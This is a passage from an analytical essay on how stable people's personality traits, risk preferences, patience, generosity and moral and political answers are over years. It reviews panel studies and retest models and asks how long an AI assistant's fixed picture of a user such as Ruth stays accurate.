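The correction relies on 38 other people, who took the test twice within two weeks. The two averages imply a reliability of about 0.74, but an estimate from so few people could easily be off by 0.1. The corrected stability would be 0.36 if the reliability were 0.64, and 0.27 if it were 0.84, so in either case most of the differences between the teenagers had not lasted.

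Average scores moved too, by about half a standard deviation per trait, mostly towards what psychologists call maturity. On any one trait, between 20 and 60% of people had changed by more than measurement error would plausibly explain. The half a standard deviation agrees well with the newest evidence. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight panels from four countries, with 166,971 people in all, and estimated how average scores differ between ages 15 and 90:

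| Trait | Change from 15 to 90, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 |
| Openness | −0.54 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 |

The net changes in the five traits average 0.49 standard deviations, ignoring direction. Wright and colleagues also added up every yearly rise and fall, and for conscientiousness the total came to 1.91 standard deviations, four times the net change. Some of that total is real movement back and forth, but each yearly average contains a little error, and adding up the sizes of 75 yearly differences counts that error as change.

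Shifts of this size are hard to see in a single decade. Schimmack found no steady trend in any of the Big Five among Germans between 2005 and 2017. Conscientiousness, which is expected to rise with age, was slightly lower at the end of the period than at the start.

Profile stability, or how well each person's own ordering of the ten traits lasted, matters most for a fixed target. It averaged 0.37, but fell to 0.17 after Damian and colleagues removed the part that people share. The match between each person's profile and the group's average profile at the time was 0.51 at age 16 and 0.62 at age 67.

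A typical 67-year-old resembled the average 67-year-old (0.62) much more than he resembled himself at 16 (0.37). An assistant given only his age would have described him better than one that relied on his teenage answers for fifty years. The comparison somewhat favors the average, because it is less noisy than one person's old answers and nobody in 1960 could have known what it would be in 2010. The average also partly reflects how easy each scale's statements are to agree with. Even so, the gap is much wider than among the high-school students in the previous section, whose answers from three years earlier were about as useful as the average.

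### Sixty-three years after a teacher's rating

The longest study found almost no stability. In 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 children, aged about 14, on self-confidence, perseverance, stability of moods, conscientiousness, originality and desire to excel, giving a single mark for each on a five-point scale. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced the 635 who were still alive and living in Britain, and 174 agreed to take part. At 77 they rated themselves on the same six characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too.

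After Harris and colleagues excluded three people with dementia, the correlations of the teachers' marks ranged from −0.05 to 0.12 with the self-ratings and from −0.14 to 0.12 with the ratings by friends and relatives. They also combined the six marks into a score they call dependability, which correlated at −0.04 with the later self-rating. None of the positive correlations was statistically significant.

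Other long studies, most of which Harris and colleagues review, found more:

| Group | Age at start and end | Years | Retest correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-aged men | 47, 77 | 30 | 0.28 to 0.74 |
| Hawaiian schoolchildren, rated by teachers and later by themselves | 6–12, about 50 | 40 | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Harvard alumni | 22, 67 | 45 | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| Project Talent | 16, 67 | 50 | 0.23 on average |
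| Scottish schoolchildren, rated by teachers and later by themselves | 14, 77 | 63 | −0.05 to 0.12 |

The men first tested in middle age stand out, even though the interval between their tests was long and ended when they were 77. Age at the first test seems to matter at least as much as the length of the interval.

An obvious suspect in the Scottish result is the change of rater. Two people describing the same person at the same moment agree only in part. At 77, the participants' self-ratings correlated with those of friends and relatives at 0.39 on average. Suppose that the teachers and the children would have agreed equally well in 1950, and that true stability was 0.31, as in Project Talent. The expected correlation is then

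0.31 × 0.39 = 0.12

With 171 people, chance can move a single correlation by about 0.15 in either direction, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that size. The average across all twelve correlations was about 0.03. The teachers' marks may have been poor measurements. Each was a single item of unknown reliability, and teachers seem to have given better marks to cleverer children, since marks for dependability correlated at 0.39 with an intelligence test taken at age 11.

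Those who survived and volunteered had been more dependable as children than the rest. Their childhood dependability also varied less, with a variance 82% of the original sample's, which would lower a small correlation by only about a tenth.

These explanations have limits. The Hawaiian study also began with teachers' ratings, and two of its five traits still had a stability of 0.25 or more after forty years. A more elaborate model by Harris and colleagues, which allowed for differences between raters, estimated 63-year stability at 0.26 for the trait "stability of moods" and 0.22 for conscientiousness, but the margins of error were very wide and the model relied on strong assumptions. Harris and colleagues conclude that hardly any relationship remains after 63 years, but the data fit a true stability of 0.2 or 0.3 about as well.

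The people in the sample were not unusual either. Deary and Brett (2015), in *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, followed up the same Scottish sample and found that reading test scores at age 77 correlated at 0.72 with intelligence test scores at age 11. Differences between people on these tests largely persisted over 66 years, and unlike a personality rating, a test score doesn't depend on who does the rating.

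### Whether stability falls towards zero or levels off

None of these studies covers every interval someone might want, so researchers fit curves to the retest correlations they have. In 1984, James Conley proposed that people keep a constant share of their stability each year. He put it at 0.98 for traits such as extraversion and neuroticism:

retest correlation after t years = reliability × 0.98ᵗ

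The losses compound each year, so stability eventually falls toward zero. Conley's annual rate for intelligence was 0.99, which implies a correlation of 0.52 after 66 years, even with a perfect test. The Scots' correlation was much higher, at 0.72, so his rate was too low, at least for intelligence.

Anusic and Schimmack assume instead that part of each trait never changes. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, who apply the model to people's willingness to take risks, write it as

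retest correlation after t years = rel × (change × (stabchᵗ − 1) + 1)

It has three parameters, each between 0 and 1:

- rel is the reliability of the measure;
- change is the share of the reliable differences between people that comes from factors that can change;
- stabch is how much of the changing part survives from one year to the next.

At t = 0 the part in brackets equals 1, so the correlation equals rel. As t grows, stabchᵗ shrinks towards zero and the correlation approaches rel × (1 − change). Conley's model is the special case in which change is 1 and stabch is 0.98. The dispute is therefore about whether change is below 1 and, if so, by how much.

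Anusic and Schimmack put the changing share of personality at 0.17, which leaves a fixed share of 0.83. Schimmack later wrote that about 0.3 of the changing part survives each year, but in the same place he recalled the fixed share as 0.7. His own analysis of the German panel, with four waves over twelve years, gives an average fixed share of 0.69 and a yearly survival of 0.74 for the changing part. That analysis is a blog post without peer review, but four waves from the same people suit the question better than a collection of small studies. The table leaves out reliability, so it shows stability corrected for measurement error.

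| Years | Conley | Levelling off, 2016 estimates | Levelling off, German panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The choice of model matters fairly little for a target set ten years ago but a great deal for one set fifty years ago. At fifty years, the Project Talent figure of 0.31 is close to Conley's 0.36 and far from the other two. A constant rate of 0.977 a year would give 0.31.

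Project Talent started with sixteen-year-olds, and Anusic and Schimmack found that stability rises with age, so their average was not meant for that group. Replication Index reports a fairer test, using people who were adults at the start. The survey, Midlife in the United States, measured the Big Five three times, about ten years apart. The correlations averaged 0.82 over ten years and 0.77 over twenty. Dividing the second by the first cancels out reliability and gives 0.94. Conley's rate implies a ratio of 0.82, the German estimates imply 0.98 and the 2016 estimates imply 1.00.

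After the first ten years, these adults kept changing more than the levelling-off estimates predict, but much more slowly than Conley expected. By Heise's method, they kept more than 99% of their stability each year. Conley replied under the post that using the same questionnaire every time makes people look too stable, and that he had meant his rate for similar but not identical tests. His objection is reasonable, since people may misread the same question in the same way each time.

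Both results make sense if the rate depends on age. If people keep 0.9935 of their stability each year from age 30, as the American adults did, they have 0.79 of it left at 67. For the Project Talent students to end at 0.31, their stability would have had to fall to about 0.39 by age 30, a yearly rate of about 0.94, which is also the rate for the medical students. The data are too rough to read much into so close a match, but other studies point the same way. Damian and colleagues cite two that began in childhood, one lasting 20 years and the other 40, and average stability was about 0.20 in both. Most of the loss had apparently happened by 30.

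It is still unclear whether these correlations eventually level off above zero. There are good reasons to expect that they do, since people keep their genes and tend to seek out similar surroundings. In 2005, Fraley and Roberts used shorter studies to predict that raw correlations for traits first measured in adolescence would settle at about 0.20, and Project Talent found 0.23. But Conley's rate, which implies no levelling off, predicts 0.27 with a reliability of 0.74, and that is about as close. Two measurements fifty years apart can't show whether the correlation had stopped falling, but they do limit how high it could settle. The part of a sixteen-year-old's personality that never changes can't be larger than what was left at 67, or roughly a third.

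Ruth was past the period of fastest trait change when she set up her assistant at thirty-one. At the American adults' rate, a description of her traits from that age would have a corrected stability of about 0.73 by the time she was eighty. This estimate extends a rate measured over twenty years to nearly fifty, and Seifert and colleagues' results suggest that the estimate would be too high if her health failed.

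## Willingness to take risks: what people say and what they choose

Personality traits shape what people want, but an assistant has to act on the wants themselves. Willingness to take risks is closer to a want, and it affects how Ruth's assistant should plan her spending, one of the jobs she gave it. Her savings belong in the bank if she hates losing money, but more of them could go into shares if she doesn't much mind. Researchers have measured this preference through what people say, what they habitually do and what they choose, and these measures often give different results. The accuracy of a fixed target therefore depends on which measure it was based on as well as how old it is.

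### Three kinds of measure

Bagaïni and colleagues, whose version of the three-parameter model appeared in the previous section, searched for surveys that had measured the same people's attitude to risk more than once. They found 33 panels, which they divided by country into 57 samples. Together these contain 579,114 respondents and 358 different measures, of three kinds:

| Kind | Example | Reliability | Most and least reliable domain |
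|---|---|---|---|
| Stated propensity | Are you generally willing to take risks, or do you try to avoid them? | 0.61 | recreation 0.66, work 0.52 |
| Reported frequency | How many times in the last seven days have you had an alcoholic drink? | 0.60 | smoking 0.91, ethical conduct 0.18 |
| Choices in tasks | How far does the person pump up a simulated balloon that may burst? | 0.25 | investment 0.33, insurance 0.21 |

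The reliabilities are estimates from the three-parameter model. Choice tasks are the least reliable, even though most of them consist of many trials and most of the questions about attitudes and habits are single items. The estimate for choice tasks also uses the least data, 1,674 of the 74,264 retest correlations, and covers only decisions about money and work.

The model's other two parameters, which describe how much of a preference can change and how quickly, were similar for all three kinds of measure. Stated willingness to take risks was slightly less stable than the Big Five traits, and its stability peaked in middle age. Drinking, smoking and drug use followed the same pattern. Choice tasks showed no clear pattern with age, but they were so noisy that one would be hard to see.

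So a target built from a few choices starts out less accurate than one built from answers, but it doesn't seem to lose accuracy faster. Suppose Ruth's assistant never asks her about risk and infers her attitude from one small investment decision in her first week. If that decision is as noisy as the average task, the estimate correlates with her true attitude at √0.25, or 0.5, on the day the assistant makes it.

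Collecting more choices should help. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, five tasks with a reliability of 0.25 each have a combined reliability of about 0.63, roughly the same as one question about her attitude. But the formula applies only if all five tasks measure the same thing, which is doubtful.

### How little the measures agree

On average, stated propensity correlated with choices in tasks at 0.15 and with reported frequency at 0.06, and reported frequency correlated with choices at 0.02. Noise explains only part of why these figures are so low. Correcting for the unreliability of both measures raises the 0.15 to about 0.38, but it raises the 0.06 only to 0.10, because questions about attitudes and questions about habits are both fairly reliable already. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different areas of life, such as using a question about investing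 to predict how much someone smokes. Bagaïni and colleagues found that two measures agreed better if they were of the same kind or covered the same area, and that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement.

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports on 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, who each completed 39 measures, including nearly every common test of risk preference, over a full day. The average correlation between two different choice tasks was only 0.08. When the researchers ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the result looked almost the same as if they had ranked people at random.

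The disagreement has practical consequences in the Netherlands, where the law was about to require pension funds to measure their members' attitude to risk and use it in deciding how to invest. For *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample* (2022), Goossens, Knoef and colleagues tried three methods on 1,601 members of the construction industry's fund. Members picked one of four pensions with different risks, then made five choices between a safer and a riskier pension, and finally divided €10,000 between a payment in one year and a later payment with interest. Each method yields a value for γ in the utility function

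u(x) = x^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

where x is the amount of money. A γ of 0 means that a person cares only about the average payout, and a higher γ means that she dislikes risk more. To see what the differences amount to, take a pension that will pay either €1,000 or €2,000 a month, depending on a coin toss. The last column gives the certain pension that someone with the median γ would accept instead.

| Method | Median γ | Certain pension worth as much as the coin toss |
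|---|---|---|
| One pension out of four | 3.11 | €1,260 |
| Five successive choices | 5.55 | €1,150 |
| Dividing money over time | 0.23 | €1,480 |

A fund that used the last method would conclude that its members hardly mind risk, while one that used the second would conclude that they will pay a lot to avoid it. The methods also ranked members differently. The two that used risky pensions correlated at 0.46, but neither correlated with the third at more than 0.01. The third method is a weak test of consistency, though, because both of its payments are certain. It infers γ from how evenly people spread money over the years, which may be a separate preference from their willingness to take risks.

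Goossens and colleagues reproduced the inconsistency in a simulation in which half the members answered each method at random. They suggest that real members may have been confused or may not have known what they wanted. If so, the members didn't notice, since the median member rated his certainty at 3 out of 4 for every method.

### Whether choices reveal more than words

Many economists would still trust the choices, because a man risks nothing by calling himself a daredevil but can lose his own money on a bet. If they are right, an assistant should pay more attention to what Ruth does than to what she says.

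Paying people according to their choices has not made risk-taking tasks more reliable than asking people about their risk-taking. Frey and colleagues used eight tasks, seven of which paid people according to what they chose. When 109 of the participants came back six months later, their choices correlated with their earlier ones at 0.46 on average, compared with 0.68 for stated attitudes and 0.65 for reported habits. The stakes may have been too small to make people think hard, but the questionnaires were more reliable even though they paid nothing for any particular answer.

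Consistent self-reports can still be wrong, because someone with a flattering picture of himself can describe it the same way every time. A better test is whether a measure predicts anything outside itself. In the Basel and Berlin data, the risky activities people reported correlated at 0.13 with their stated attitudes and at 0.03 with their choices in tasks. Since people reported both their attitudes and their activities, a distorted self-image could have raised the first figure. Frey and colleagues also cite research on impulsivity, a related trait, that partly avoids this problem. People's descriptions of their own impulsivity correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, while the correlation for tasks was about 0.1. Self-reports also predicted drug use, teenage pregnancy and financial security better than tasks did. For risk taking itself, Bagaïni and colleagues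 found few studies that test measures against objective outcomes such as hospital visits or arrests.

Some choice tasks are much more reliable. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports high reliability for two of them, with estimates that were remarkably stable over time. These estimates correlated well with the financial decisions people reported, but hardly at all with their decisions in other important areas. Choices about money may therefore be a good basis for a target about money but a poor one for predicting how much risk Ruth would accept in changing jobs.

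The argument for relying on choices is also stronger for real-life behaviour than for a balloon game on a screen. Smoking had the highest reliability of anything Bagaïni and colleagues studied, and a long record of what Ruth does with her savings would probably measure her willingness to take risks better than a questionnaire or a game. But real behaviour reflects more than preferences. Dangerous driving also depends on having access to a car, and a heavy smoker may be addicted and want to stop, in which case an assistant that learned only from his purchases would keep ordering him cigarettes.

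### Preferences made up on the spot

Psychologists who hold that preferences are constructed offer a more radical explanation for the disagreement. They think people often have no stored answer to a question such as how much risk to take with a pension, and instead form one when asked, based on the wording, the layout of the options and their mood. If they are right, a target fixed at the start would record a reaction to a questionnaire, and no later measurement could show whether the underlying preference had changed, because there would be no underlying preference to measure.

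The choice tasks fit this account fairly well. People's answers to the same task six months apart correlated at 0.46, but their answers to two different tasks on the same day correlated at 0.08. If people had been guessing, both figures would be close to zero. Their answers to each task seem to have depended on something lasting that mostly didn't affect their answers to other tasks, such as a reaction to the task's format or a skill it required. Frey and colleagues report that people who were better with numbers took slightly more risks in the lottery tasks.

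The account is harder to reconcile with what people said about themselves. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor, a single score for what the 39 measures had in common, and people's scores correlated at 0.85 with their scores six months later. The factor accounted for about 19% of the variation in the measures and almost none of the variation in the choice tasks, and six months is short compared with the decades covered by the personality studies. But the correlation suggests that people differ in a general attitude to risk that lasts beyond the moment someone asks about it.

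Someone who believes that people construct their preferences when asked could answer that they build the same reply each time from the same information. Frey and colleagues themselves suggest that a person who hears a general question about risk thinks back to episodes from her own life, and that this is why her answers agree. It makes little difference to an assistant whether Ruth recalls a stored attitude or rebuilds the same one each time. It would matter after a bad investment or a lucky one, because she would have new episodes to think back to and her answer might change.

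The weaker version of the theory seems more plausible. Ruth probably has a general attitude to risk that an assistant could usefully record, but no existing preference between two pension plans she has never seen. If an assistant stored her choice between those plans as a lasting preference, it could be recording an effect of how the plans were laid out.

### Patience and generosity

Economists usually measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability* (2024) combined 39 samples of people who had made such choices, or choices between certain and uncertain rewards, more than once. The average retest correlation was 0.67, and neither average patience nor average risk-taking shifted significantly. Agreement between tests was highest among adults, for choices about money,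 and when people repeated the test within a month.

That is far above the 0.25 for choices in the risk panels, so the use of choices can't by itself explain the low figure. The panels gave the general public long and often complicated tasks, whereas a choice between £50 today and £75 next month needs little explanation.

Longer studies of patience are scarcer. Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, used real payments in a two-year study of about 1,400 people. Average patience didn't change, and they describe the correlations for individuals as high for this kind of work. A review by Chuang and Schechter (2015), *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, lists the correlation as 0.40 for 250 low-income Americans. If the task's reliability was close to the average of 0.67, the two-year correlation corrected for measurement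 error would be about 0.6, but the task's actual reliability is unknown.

There is too little evidence to estimate how fast generosity and cooperation change. Chuang and Schechter found only one study with more than 100 people, in which 196 Vietnamese people played a game about contributing to a common fund, then played it again six years later. The correlations between the two rounds were 0.12 to 0.28. The true correlations may be even lower, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to publish.

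Chuang and Schechter added their own panel from rural Paraguay, where they questioned villagers four times between 2002 and 2010. Answers to survey questions, such as what share of their neighbours they trusted or whether they would retaliate against someone who put them in a difficult position, were very stable. But the amount of money villagers gave away in games was only weakly related to what they had given before, and the risks they took in experiments were unrelated to the risks they had taken before. The contrast is less striking than it looks because the experiments changed between rounds, from a real bet on a die in 2002 to imaginary lotteries later, and because villagers, whose median schooling was five years, may have found the games confusing. Trust is also partly a belief about the neighbours, so a steady answer may mean that the village stayed the same.

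### After a recession or a disaster

The Paraguayan data give little sign that a sharp change in circumstances shifts preferences faster than the panel averages suggest. Lost income, illness and theft had no consistent effect on people's answers or choices, except that people who had been ill gave away somewhat less. Most of the earlier studies that Chuang and Schechter review also found that changes in income, employment or health did not affect attitudes to risk.

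Shocks that hit everyone at once seem to matter more, at least for the young. Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2024) review this research in *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* and conclude that the effects are stronger and last longer when people experience the shock in early adulthood. Americans who had lived through high stock returns (the 90th percentile) were about 10 percentage points more likely to report a high tolerance for risk than those who had lived through low ones (the 10th), and were also more likely to own shares. Much of this seems to be a change in beliefs. People who had seen higher returns expected higher returns in future, and their experience with shares affected whether they held shares but not bonds. Better forecasts might therefore bring someone who had lived through low returns back to the stock market, even if she felt the same about losing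 money.

Generosity may change more deeply. In data on about 65,000 people in 75 countries, those who had lived through a recession as young adults scored lower for the rest of their lives on a combined measure of trust, altruism and reciprocity. The gap was about as large as the one between men and women. It arose mostly because they were less willing to return a kindness. Their trust and altruism, taken separately, hardly differed from other people's.

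Studies used to contradict each other on how natural disasters affect people's willingness to take risks. Of those that Chuang and Schechter list, five found that people became more averse to risk, six found that they became less averse, and two found no effect or no consistent one. Most had no data from before the disaster, so they had to compare victims with people elsewhere, who may have been different all along.

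Newer studies tend to find that people are more cautious after disasters or extreme weather. Constantino, d'Adda and colleagues (2024) report in *Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences* that people in 64 countries who had recently been through a disaster were on average more averse to risk, less patient and less generous. Jaramillo, LaFave and Novak (2025), in *Extreme Weather Events Impact Risk Tolerance and Time Preferences*, followed the same Indonesians over time and found that each additional year of low rainfall made them more likely to be impatient and averse to risk.

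It is less certain how long such effects last. In *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences*, Kiely and Sugastti (2026) found that people in Vietnam hit by Typhoon Ketsana in 2009 were more averse to risk a year later and remained so for up to four years. In *The Stability and Evolution of Risk Attitudes and Time Preferences*, Thamarapani and Rockmore (2021) found that the effects of earthquakes differed between men and women after one year and had vanished within eight years. They attribute the disappearance partly to recovery efforts. If people typically become more cautious after a disaster and then recover, an assistant that fixed its target in the year after one would record an unusually cautious person, and the target could become less accurate as she recovered.

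## Moral and political judgements asked again after days, months and years

People's answers to moral and political questions change even without an obvious reason such as living through a typhoon, sometimes from one day to the next. Developers who want an AI system to follow people's moral views usually survey people once and fit a model to the answers. The model's accuracy is limited by how often the same people would have answered differently on another day.

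### Kidney choices repeated over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran an earlier and smaller version of the kidney experiment that Keswani's team later extended to more than 400 people. Participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six pairs came back in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that people were less likely to recognise them. Three of the six were easy and three were hard. This is one of the hard ones:

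| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | normal | overweight |

About 63% of answers gave the kidney to Patient A. The researchers also calculated how often each person made their usual choice on each pair of patients. The average was above 99% on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs in the second and larger of their two studies, it was 86 to 88%, so 12 to 14% of answers went against the person's usual choice. Only five of the 52 people in that study chose the same patient every time on all six pairs.

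Two single answers from the same person disagree more often than that, because either may differ from that person's usual answer. Judging by the published averages and spreads, two such answers to the same hard pair would differ about one time in five. The samples were small, and the participants were paid online volunteers with nothing at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might change their answers less often, or for different reasons.

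People were steadier when the two patients' priority scores were further apart, and this gap was the best predictor of switching. The researchers calculated the scores by estimating how much weight each participant gave to each feature and adding up the weights for each patient. The correlation between the gap and steadiness was 0.43 across the hard pairs. Having more features to compare didn't clearly matter. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the switching either, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one of the hard pairs).

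Someone who finds two patients equally deserving may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without having changed her mind. An AI system trained on Monday's answer would still treat it as a preference. The system can't simply skip the close calls, because they give the most information about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that the patients would care which of them was chosen.

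They then tested how stable a whole model of a person is by fitting a separate model to each session's answers and having the models choose between every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average. Models of two different people agreed on 73%, but this comparison somewhat understates the advantage of having asked the right person, because each model of a different person used all of that person's sessions and so contained less noise. An imaginary participant who follows one rule perfectly provides a better comparison. Models fitted to her separate sessions agreed on 89% of pairs, so about half of the disagreement between one person's sessions would have arisen even if that person had been perfectly consistent.

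People waver about as much on other moral questions as they do on kidney allocation. Sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, are standard in moral psychology. In earlier research cited by Boerstler and colleagues, 8 to 20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, switched between "should" and "should not" when asked again after about a week. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgements about dilemmas were about as stable as judgements about general moral statements from two questionnaires. He also found the changes hard to explain as people changing their minds for a reason. Most of them therefore don't seem to be the reflective changes that Keswani and colleagues want an AI to follow.

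### Self-consistency as a ceiling for simulated people

If people can't fully reproduce their own answers, a machine that imitates them shouldn't be expected to either. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) designed a test that allowed for this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in questionnaires, including the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes. The researchers then gave a language model what each person had said, withholding the answers it had to predict, and told it to answer as that person would.

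Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again. On 150 GSS questions, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The table compares this with the simulated copies in the latest version of the paper. Most of these copies use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | As a share of 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
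| Copy based on age, sex and other demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Copy based on the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Copy based on the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, from a smaller model also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column gives the kind of figure that made the project well known. When the first version appeared, Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reported that the copies matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI clones of people's personalities, warns readers not to mistake this for raw agreement. Always giving the sample's most common answer would also score 75% on this scale. From that baseline, the copies based on interviews alone closed half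 of the gap to the participants' own consistency, and the best copies closed nearly four-fifths of it.

Dividing accuracy by self-consistency is still fairer than expecting 100%. About a fifth of people's answers differ the second time because of misread questions, passing moods, real uncertainty and perhaps a little real change, and their first answers couldn't predict much of that. Even with a perfect copy of Ruth's answers from two weeks ago, her assistant would be right about her answers today only about 80% of the time.

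This ceiling applies to a copy of one day's answers, and a system that knew her usual answers could go higher. Suppose Ruth gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question on 88.5% of days, and whatever makes her deviate has nothing to do with the day before. Two of her answers then match with a probability of

0.885² + 0.115² = 0.80

but a copy that always gave her usual answer would match her 88.5% of the time. The extra accuracy is available only to someone who has asked more than once, or who can work out from everything else she says which answers were slips.

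A detailed record also makes a copy less like an average person. Copies based only on demographics agreed with the person 61% of the time, but with a simulation given no information about her 75% of the time. When interviews and surveys were added, agreement with the person rose to 73% and agreement with the simulation fell to 64%. The extra detail did not help in games for real money, where no copy based only on the person's own details predicted choices better than the group average did. As with the choice tasks in the previous section, what people said about themselves was of little use in predicting how they would play.

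*Identity from the Outside* describes the evidence as not longitudinal, so it doesn't show how a copy's accuracy changes over the years. A copy that does well after two weeks could do badly after ten years if the variation seen over two weeks grows into lasting change.

### Settled answers or lasting change

American opinion on interracial marriage changed greatly after 1972, and sociologists have argued about whether individuals changed their minds or older people died and were replaced by younger ones with different opinions. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) turned each explanation into a model of how one person answers the same question year after year.

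In the first, which they call settled dispositions, each person has a fixed baseline U, and every answer is that baseline plus something temporary:

yₜ = U + vₜ

In the second, active updating, each answer starts from the previous one, and whatever moved it stays in:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here yₜ is the answer at time t and vₜ is everything new that affects it. Both models allow answers to vary a lot or a little. After a change, the person tends to return to her baseline under the settled model, while under the updating model her new answer becomes the starting point for the next one.

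Two interviews can't separate the models, because both predict that some answers will differ. With three interviews it becomes possible. Suppose Ruth scores her agreement with a statement at 2 in the first interview and at 4 in the second. If she has a settled disposition, the two answers are equally good evidence of it, and the best guess for the third is 3. If she updates, the 2 is out of date and the best guess is 4. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation:

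expected third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

The constant α captures any shift that everyone shares, and β measures how predictable people are. The weight on the more recent answer is φ, which is 0.5 if that answer predicts no better than the older one and approaches 1 if only the recent one counts.

They estimated φ for 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, using three GSS panels run between 2006 and 2014. Each panel interviewed the same adults three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions, about 40%. Most of the others showed only a little updating, and most of the φ values were between 0.5 and 0.6.

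One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of their underlying views had changed, about half (129) would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, under 1% of the sample, had changed for good. This looks like an undercount, because the expected 129 include some people who had changed for good. If everyone who changed for good kept the new answer and half of the others repeated it by chance, then 37 people changed for good, or 1.6% of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's own count, under 1% of people changed for good on most of the 183 questions and no more than 5% did on any, and these shares would still be small if doubled.

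*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied a different statistical method to the same questions. The new method compares how well versions of the two models reproduce the answers from all three interviews, whereas the earlier method only predicted those from the third. Treating each panel separately gave 536 cases. The settled model fitted better in 71% of these, the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Because both papers use the same answers, the second checks the method but adds no new evidence about people.

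### Where lasting change shows up

Lasting change was more common in behaviour than in private opinions. In the second analysis, half of the cases about religious behaviour, such as going to church, and 41% of those about social behaviour, such as going to bars, favoured updating. Someone who joins a church makes friends there, which gives her a reason to keep coming. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home favoured updating in all three panels. The gun result is evidence that the method works, since a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

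Civil liberties, gender and social trust were at the other end, with 86 to 91% of cases favouring settled dispositions. The results for politics were mixed. People who changed party tended to stay with the new one, but people who came to describe themselves as more liberal or more conservative tended to drift back, at least after 30.

Opinions on gay rights were the exception among private attitudes. All six questions showed some updating, in years when leading Democrats, including President Obama, and some leading Republicans came out in favour of gay marriage. Support for legalising marijuana also rose a lot in recent decades, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on that issue and attribute the rise mainly to younger people replacing older ones. A moral view that has held steady for years can therefore change permanently when public debate changes, and nobody can predict from a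 four-year survey when that will happen.

Some apparent changes of opinion reflected changes in the world. The highest φ was for confidence in the leaders of the executive branch of the federal government. It was 0.95 in the panel where Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. A person who trusted one president and not the other may have had the same political values throughout, but an assistant that had stored "trusts the government" would still have been wrong after the election.

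Age mattered less consistently than it did for values and traits. Of the 108 questions with any sign of updating, 22 showed a reasonably consistent difference between younger and older adults. On most of these, younger adults showed more lasting change, and on some, such as whether most people can be trusted, the signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30. On eight questions, older adults showed more lasting change. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people probably don't think about seriously until their own parents grow old.

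### Why four years may be too short

The low φ values seem to suggest that an old moral or political target lasts almost indefinitely. They are also what slow, lasting change would look like in a noisy survey. Suppose people's true positions keep 95% of their stability over each two-year gap, with the losses compounding as in Conley's model of personality, and that the question has a reliability of 0.7. The first and second answers then correlate at 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665, and so do the second and third. The first and third correlate at 0.7 × 0.95², or 0.632. The weight on the more recent answer comes out at

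φ = (1 − 0.7 × 0.95²) ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.95² + 0.95 × (1 − 0.7)) = 0.56

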